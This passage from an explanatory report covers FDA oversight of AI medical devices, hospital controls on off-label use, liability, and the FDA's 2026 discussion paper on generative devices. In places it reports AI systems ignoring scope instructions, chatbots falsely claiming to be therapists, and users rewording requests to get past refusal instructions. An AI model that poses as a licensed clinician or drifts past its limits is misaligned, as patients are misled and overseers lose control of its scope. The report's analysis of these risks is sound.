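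Accuracy can also fall without any change to the software, such as when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat different patients. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing AI devices after sale, notes that this gradual decline is not a reportable event. If a device has a plan, the FDA expects its maker to monitor performance, but most devices have no plan.

### What hospitals can do

A hospital can start with an inventory that records each AI device's software version, its exact indications and the departments that use it. The hospital needs this list to compare the logs with the clearance and to notice when an update has changed the product.

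Local testing means running the software on the hospital's own scans, ideally before anyone relies on it. It would have been useful at hospital A in Kunst and colleagues' stroke study, where the software caught fewer blockages than its maker had reported. But one hospital may have too few cases to learn much. If software catches 18 of 20 clots, its measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent, which is too wide to tell an excellent program from a poor one. The hospital would know even less about children or any other small group.

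Registries pool results from many sites. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which compares the output of imaging software with radiologists' findings. A registry that also records age and scanner model could show that a program performs badly in infants or on one manufacturer's machines. It would not show what a doctor did between the software's result and the radiologist's report.

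Accreditation bodies have begun to ask for this kind of work. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, announced a partnership with the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI in June 2025 (Joint Commission, 2025). Their joint guidance, issued on 17 September, has seven elements (Duane Morris, *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance*, 2025), including governance, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary safety reporting (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*). The trade magazine 24x7 adds that hospitals should have policies on local validation and use.

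In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification based on the guidance (DHInsights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). URAC, another accreditation organisation, had planned to launch its own health care AI accreditation in the third quarter of 2025 (Healthcare Innovation, *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification*, 2025).

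The Joint Commission's certification is voluntary, so the hospitals most likely to apply are those that already manage their AI well. It is also too new for anyone to know whether certified hospitals use devices off-label less often. A policy on local validation will do little to keep a device within its scope unless the policy also lists the device's cleared indications.

### Checking claims against clearances

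To check a maker's claim, a hospital must first find the device's clearance among public summaries that the FDA's website cannot search. *FDA AI Search* (Kavishwar and Lotter, 2026) describes a website that searches the summaries of 1,247 AI devices. A language model extracts keywords and a statement of purpose from each summary, along with questions a clinician might ask. The site ranks devices by how closely they match the query in meaning, and also looks for matching words.

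The researchers tested the site on the devices that McNamara and colleagues had catalogued. When they searched for a disease and a type of scan, a matching device ranked first 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for a search on words alone. They describe 140 queries, but their percentages are consistent with 41 distinct queries, so the margin of error is wide.

The site is less useful for finding a device's limits. A search for "mammography AI for GE machines" returned mammography products, some of which do not work with GE equipment. A buyer would still have to read each product's indications, and the site does not compare them with the maker's advertising.

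*Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024) describes an early attempt to automate that comparison for drugs, meant to stop AI shopping assistants from recommending unapproved uses. The system identified the drug and the diseases in an assistant's answer and looked up the drug's approved uses in an FDA database. If a disease was not among them, a second model judged whether the answer amounted to a recommendation.

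In 2024, Lopez-Martinez, who worked at Amazon, put 14,300 artificial questions about 35 drugs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released that year. A system for detecting off-label recommendations flagged 15.4 percent of the answers. In a sample that people had checked, about one flag in seven was a false alarm, and the system missed about one in five real off-label recommendations. The questions all concerned known off-label uses, so the 15.4 percent does not apply to ordinary customers. The system looked only at diseases, so it would have missed a recommendation for a patient outside the approved age range.

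Language models have improved a great deal since then, and Zapotoczny and colleagues have already used one to collect the indications of AI devices. A checker for devices could compare a database like theirs with the text of each maker's website on every part of the cleared scope. The FDA could run it without an inspection, though a person would have to review the claims it flagged.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

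Lawsuits can also discourage use outside the cleared scope. State law governs most of them, and the rules vary by state. A patient who sues a clinician for malpractice must show that the clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and caused the harm. Off-label use is not negligent in itself. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as choosing unsuitable equipment or failing to set safe policies.

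A patient can sue the maker under product liability law, usually by arguing that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate. Courts have disagreed about whether software on its own counts as a product. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most product liability claims against devices with premarket approval. Devices cleared through a 510(k) generally lack this protection, so most makers of AI devices cannot rely on it. But in most states a maker can satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then expected to protect the patient.

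If a neurologist treats a missing alert as a negative result, the neurologist is the easiest party for the patient to sue. The maker can point to a label saying that the software does not diagnose. The maker therefore has reason to write strong disclaimers but much less reason to redesign the alert, although only the maker can change the software. The patient's lawyer could answer that the misuse was foreseeable, and the FDA's 2022 letter on stroke software would support that argument.

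Liability can also discourage hospitals from looking for problems. A hospital that compares its logs with the indications and finds hundreds of children's scans has created evidence that it knew about the off-label use, which could help a patient's lawyer if the hospital does nothing. A maker that studies how customers use its product faces a similar risk, because a patient could argue that it knew enough to warn doctors.

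Baroudi and colleagues report that clinicians may face greater liability if AI gives them a recommendation outside the standard of care than if they had no AI advice. The legally safest course would then be to follow the software only when it agrees with usual practice. That would limit reckless off-label use but also discourage doctors from following the software when it is right and usual practice is wrong.

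### One device and every control

The table shows what each control would probably catch with the hypothetical clot program, which is cleared only for triage of adults' chest CT scans.

| Control | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label and training | Off-label use by a doctor who knows and remembers the limits | Off-label use by anyone who has not read them |
| Input check | A ten-year-old's scan, or a scan with the wrong protocol | Misuse of the result from a suitable scan |
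| Worklist rule | An unflagged clot, once a radiologist reads the scan | A decision made before the reading |
| PCCP | An update that fails its agreed test | A change that the maker wrongly considers minor |
| Inventory and local testing | An unexpected new version, or poor accuracy on the hospital's scanners | Errors in groups with few patients |
| Registry | A slow decline in accuracy across many hospitals | What doctors did with the results |
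| Claims checker | "Rules out clots" on the maker's website | The same claim in a private demonstration |
| Liability | Some harm, after the fact, if the patient sues | Misuse that harms nobody or that nobody traces to the software |

Suppose a 50-year-old arrives at the emergency department at 2 a.m. with chest pain. The hospital uses the right scanner, the right protocol and the cleared version of the program, and the maker's website is accurate. The scan shows one of the 10 percent of clots that the program does not flag. The emergency doctor, who has learned that flags usually appear within minutes, sees none and sends the patient home. Three hours later a radiologist reads the scan and finds the clot.

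The case passed the input check, and the software had not changed. The worklist rule worked, but too late. The registry would record one missed clot, which is within the program's expected error rate. If staff reach the patient in time, there may be no injury to report and no lawsuit. The hospital could find such cases only by comparing the time of each discharge with the time of the radiologist's report.

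## What changes when the device is built on a generative model?

The controls that hospitals and makers use on conventional software depend on limits they can specify in advance, such as adult patients, chest CT scans and a single condition. The hypothetical clot program cannot go far beyond those limits, because it can only produce a flag. Generative AI produces new text, images or speech in response to whatever a user enters. If a hospital buys a language model to draft radiology reports, and radiologists can type questions to it, the same software may also suggest a treatment, interpret a blood test or comment on a rash, though its maker may have tested only the reports.

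According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA thinks it is harder to confine a generative AI product's intended use because the software accepts open-ended inputs, performs several subtasks and can give different answers to the same question. The software can also change when the maker rewrites its instructions, or when another company updates the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which the maker built its product.

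Testing is hard even for a narrow task. Suppose a program drafts reports on chest X-rays, and its maker wants to measure its sensitivity for each of 100 possible findings to within five percentage points. If the true sensitivity is about 90 percent, the maker needs about 140 X-rays with each finding, or 14,000 in all. For a finding that appears on one X-ray in 10,000, it would have to search about 1.4 million X-rays to find 140. Those tests would show whether the report mentions the finding, but not whether it names the correct lung. If users can also ask the program questions, the maker can't list all the tasks it would need to test.

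A maker can still narrow the product. It can remove the text box so that users can submit only an X-ray, or let fixed rules make the medical decision while the model handles only the conversation. It can also instruct the model to refuse certain requests, though a persistent user may find a wording that gets past the instruction. A disclaimer is the weakest limit because it doesn't change the software's output and works only if users read it and act on it.

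### When decision support is not a device

Some generative software needs no clearance because it meets the four conditions of the 2016 exclusion for clinical decision support. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines. It must support or advise a health care professional, which rules out software for patients. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

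A language model that answers a doctor's questions from guidelines could meet the first three conditions. The fourth is harder to meet because the model also generates the reasons and references it displays, and a plausible explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. A doctor can check the cited guideline if there is time, but probably not while treating an unstable patient.

The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces or directs it. The new version is more lenient in one respect, in that the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against otherwise qualifying software that offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically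 appropriate.

A conversation can cross this line without anyone noticing. A doctor might first ask what the guidelines recommend for pneumonia, then add the patient's age and kidney function, and finally ask which antibiotic to give now. The first answer summarizes published material, and the last is close to an order. The FDA can judge the function of conventional software once, because it stays the same.

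Many companies avoid device regulation by using generative models for other tasks. The FDA does not usually regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." The law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies to reassess products they had considered exempt, including note-taking tools that also generate clinical content.

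### General chatbots that disclaim medical use

Companies that sell general chatbots commonly state that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. These statements carry some weight because, under the intended use rule, a company can know that people ask its chatbot about their symptoms every day without the chatbot being a device, as long as the company doesn't design or promote it for that use. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview.

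The FDA dismissed WHOOP's disclaimers because its fitness band displayed an estimate of blood pressure. A chatbot can interpret a blood pressure reading that the user types in, and its maker can argue that it offers a general tool, even though a patient may act on the chatbot's interpretation as well as on WHOOP's estimate.

Instructions don't reliably limit what a chatbot does either. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on clinical scenarios after giving them the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device and telling them to stay within those criteria. Both models readily produced device-like output, especially in emergency scenarios. The FDA has treated advice in emergencies as a device function because the clinician has no time to review its basis.

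Both models are now several generations old. Newer ones follow instructions much better, so the failure rate would probably be different today. But they also know more medicine, which gives people more reason to ask them for advice. The experiment tested what the models produced when asked and did not measure whether anyone was harmed.

The clearest concern is mental health. In November 2025, the FDA's digital health advisory committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative devices that diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. In its paper for the meeting, the FDA noted that chatbots of this kind may engage with users with or without a clinician's oversight. MedTech Dive reports that William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the meeting about a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. Agnew also said that some commercial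 chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, took the problem to Congress in April 2026. According to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026), it wants chatbots to disclose that they are AI and a ban on presenting them as licensed clinicians. It also wants FDA review when a chatbot's output functions as clinical care rather than general information. That test would depend much more on what the software does for the patient than on the company's terms of use. It would be hard to apply, since the same chatbot provides both care and general information, sometimes in one reply.

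### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

After the FDA published its August 2026 discussion paper, health department spokesperson Grace Davis Jamison told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device.

That statement is hard to reconcile with the clearance the FDA gave UpDoc on 23 December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc's software as a language model that holds the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions, under a clinician's supervision. The department may count only devices in which the generative part performs the medical function, but it did not explain its definition. Either way, UpDoc fitted its product into the existing system by leaving the decisions to the protocol.

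Software can also use a foundation model without generating anything that a user reads. In January, Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared triage software based on Aidoc's own foundation model. The product has 11 newly cleared indications and three cleared earlier. Although the model is general, doctors receive only flags, and the FDA cleared the software for a list of specific conditions.

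Aidoc has also used the same model for First Read, which drafts the text of chest X-ray reports. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that First Read had received a breakthrough designation, which gives a company more contact with the FDA and priority in review but does not permit it to sell the product. MedTech Dive mentions two other breakthrough designations, one for a radiology report tool from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners and one for Modella AI software that analyses pathology images along with clinical data.

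Patients can already encounter generative treatment software that the FDA has not authorised. In December 2025 the agency announced a pilot called TEMPO, which the American Hospital Association describes as a voluntary programme tied to a new Medicare payment model for chronic conditions. Participating manufacturers may offer their devices without premarket authorisation while they collect and report performance data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

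### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has set out its thinking at length in one document, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026. It is a request for comments with 26 questions. The agency states that the document is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes.

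The FDA begins by ranking risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. The least independent software gives information without recommending anything, such as a score for the risk of a future heart problem. Next comes software whose information pushes the user towards an action, then software that acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally software that acts alone. The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output would cause. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples.

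| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department |
| Takes action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

The FDA would judge advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation would not lower its rank. The agency is considering a higher rank for software that patients use, because patients are less able to spot a mistake, and for measurements that even a doctor cannot check. It would also assess whole conversations, since one that begins with general information can end in an instruction. It would count sending too many people to the hospital as an error, as well as sending too few.

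Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the scheme does not help a developer decide whether its software is a device. The scheme also does not state how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions relate to classes I, II and III.

### Testing software like a doctor

Makers of conventional software test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. With generative devices, the FDA thinks the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical," according to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. Doctors pass examinations, work under supervision and face further checks during their careers, without being tested on every case they might meet.

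The equivalent of the examination would be benchmarking, in which the maker runs large sets of test questions through the device. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the maker would choose those relevant to its device. They include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, giving consistent answers to reworded questions, and performing equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. The maker would test the finished product, not just the foundation model. Another language model could grade the answers if it were independent of both the maker and the foundation model's developer.

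The maker would then confirm that the device works in clinical conditions. It could run the device on past patients' data, or run it live in a hospital with the output hidden from staff. It could also have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial, which the FDA would not require of every device.

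In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, Lenz (2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the testing that device makers already do. Lenz adds that pass marks should come from the design requirements a maker sets at the start, but that the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose output varies.

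### Would a competency test replace the list of indications?

A medical licence covers the whole of medicine, although the examinations test only part of it. If the FDA treated software the same way, a maker could sell a device for any medical purpose once the device passed a general examination, and a cleared scope would mean very little.

The FDA's proposal does not go that far. The maker would still state an intended use, which would determine which elements it had to test. One of the ten elements is whether the device stays within its scope when users try to trick it, plead with it or gradually lead it elsewhere. A device that refused legitimate requests would also score lower. Devices would therefore still have indications, but these would probably be broader. An indication might cover answering radiologists' questions about adults' chest X-rays, whereas the indications for today's triage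 products name each condition.

Broad indications already leave room for untested uses of imaging devices, and average competency scores could hide the same problem in generative devices. A device could answer 950 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, scoring 95 percent, and still get all 20 questions about children's doses wrong. A hospital would learn of this weakness only if the maker published results by topic and age group, which makers' public summaries have rarely included.

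The test of whether a device stays in scope would also have to be strict. A device with a 1 percent chance of going out of scope in each reply would score 99 percent on a benchmark of single questions. If its replies were independent of each other, it would go out of scope at least once in about 18 percent of conversations with 20 replies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, objects to the idea of general competence. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to test defined tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to escalate, under the conditions of intended use. The Chamber argues that this would avoid implying that software has human-like ability. Business groups often ask for lighter rules, but this request would keep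 the evidence closer to the stated use than a general examination would. Task-based tests are also more informative for hospitals, which buy software to do particular jobs.

### Watching the device and the model underneath

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker might rerun its benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in accuracy. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates.

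Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The company proposed this arrangement to the FDA in 2024 and sells the engineering work that makers would need, so it is not neutral. Its argument is still sound for failures that monitoring can detect. Lenz notes that the FDA has previously offered to accept data gathered after sale for other kinds of device, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

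The limited reporting on conventional AI devices is a good reason for caution. Generative devices would have an advantage, though, because a conversation records what the user asked. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of conversations could see that doctors were asking a device intended for adult patients about children, and how it answered. But neither the maker nor the hospital would know what the doctor did next, and patients might not want strangers reading their conversations.

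Another problem is that the foundation model's developer may change it without the device maker's knowledge. The FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would help makers detect such updates. It also proposes a voluntary "master file", in which the developer would give the agency confidential information about the model. According to Innolitics, the FDA envisions a file including where the training data came from, how the model fails on health questions, and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the proposal to the arrangement for drugs, where a maker of gel capsules can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company.

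A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose. A company that sells a general model to many industries may see no reason to share its records with a device regulator, particularly if a device maker will buy the model anyway.

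The FDA considers agentic systems separately but has not proposed separate rules for them, and some may not be devices. These systems plan and carry out a series of steps, often using other software, with fewer chances for a person to intervene. An agent might read a patient's results, decide that a drug dose is too low, write the new prescription and book a follow-up test. Misreading the results would affect every later step, so the benchmark for agents would include testing whether they notice when a tool returns an error and wait for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

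### The replies

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the 19 October 2026 deadline or soon after, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The comments offered widely differing advice.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers held responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is convincing for the model itself, which hospitals cannot inspect, but less so for how staff use it, because the hospital decides who has access and for what work. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, similarly said in MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products continue to work well, which was "not always happening",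 and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Its members had already adopted a policy in 2026 that AI should assist doctors, not make decisions on its own. Software that acts alone, at the far end of the FDA's activity axis, would conflict with that policy however well it scored. Doctors have a professional interest in this question, but they also bear much of the legal risk when software is wrong.

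The Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes making them a new classification system. It argues that a small difference in how a reviewer describes a device could then sharply change its obligations, and that companies would design products to fall just inside a boundary. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also objects to ranking software as riskier merely because patients use it, and contrasts a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine today.

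The lawyers mainly doubt whether the FDA has enough authority. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, but the monitoring proposals may need new powers. Under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative device could drift without one. The comparison with doctors raises another difficulty, because states license doctors and the FDA does not. Some of the researchers the FDA cites argue that generative AI is too broad for device regulation and propose something closer to a licence. Innolitics quotes the FDA's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." This position lets the FDA keep using familiar law, but it also makes regulation depend on a stated intended use, which is hard to define for generative software.

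Formal policy could take years. Covington says the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but its main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy case by case, authorising the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had provided for them. If the same happens with generative devices, companies will learn from the first authorised products what evidence the FDA wants. Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that many companies are holding back because no one wants to be first.
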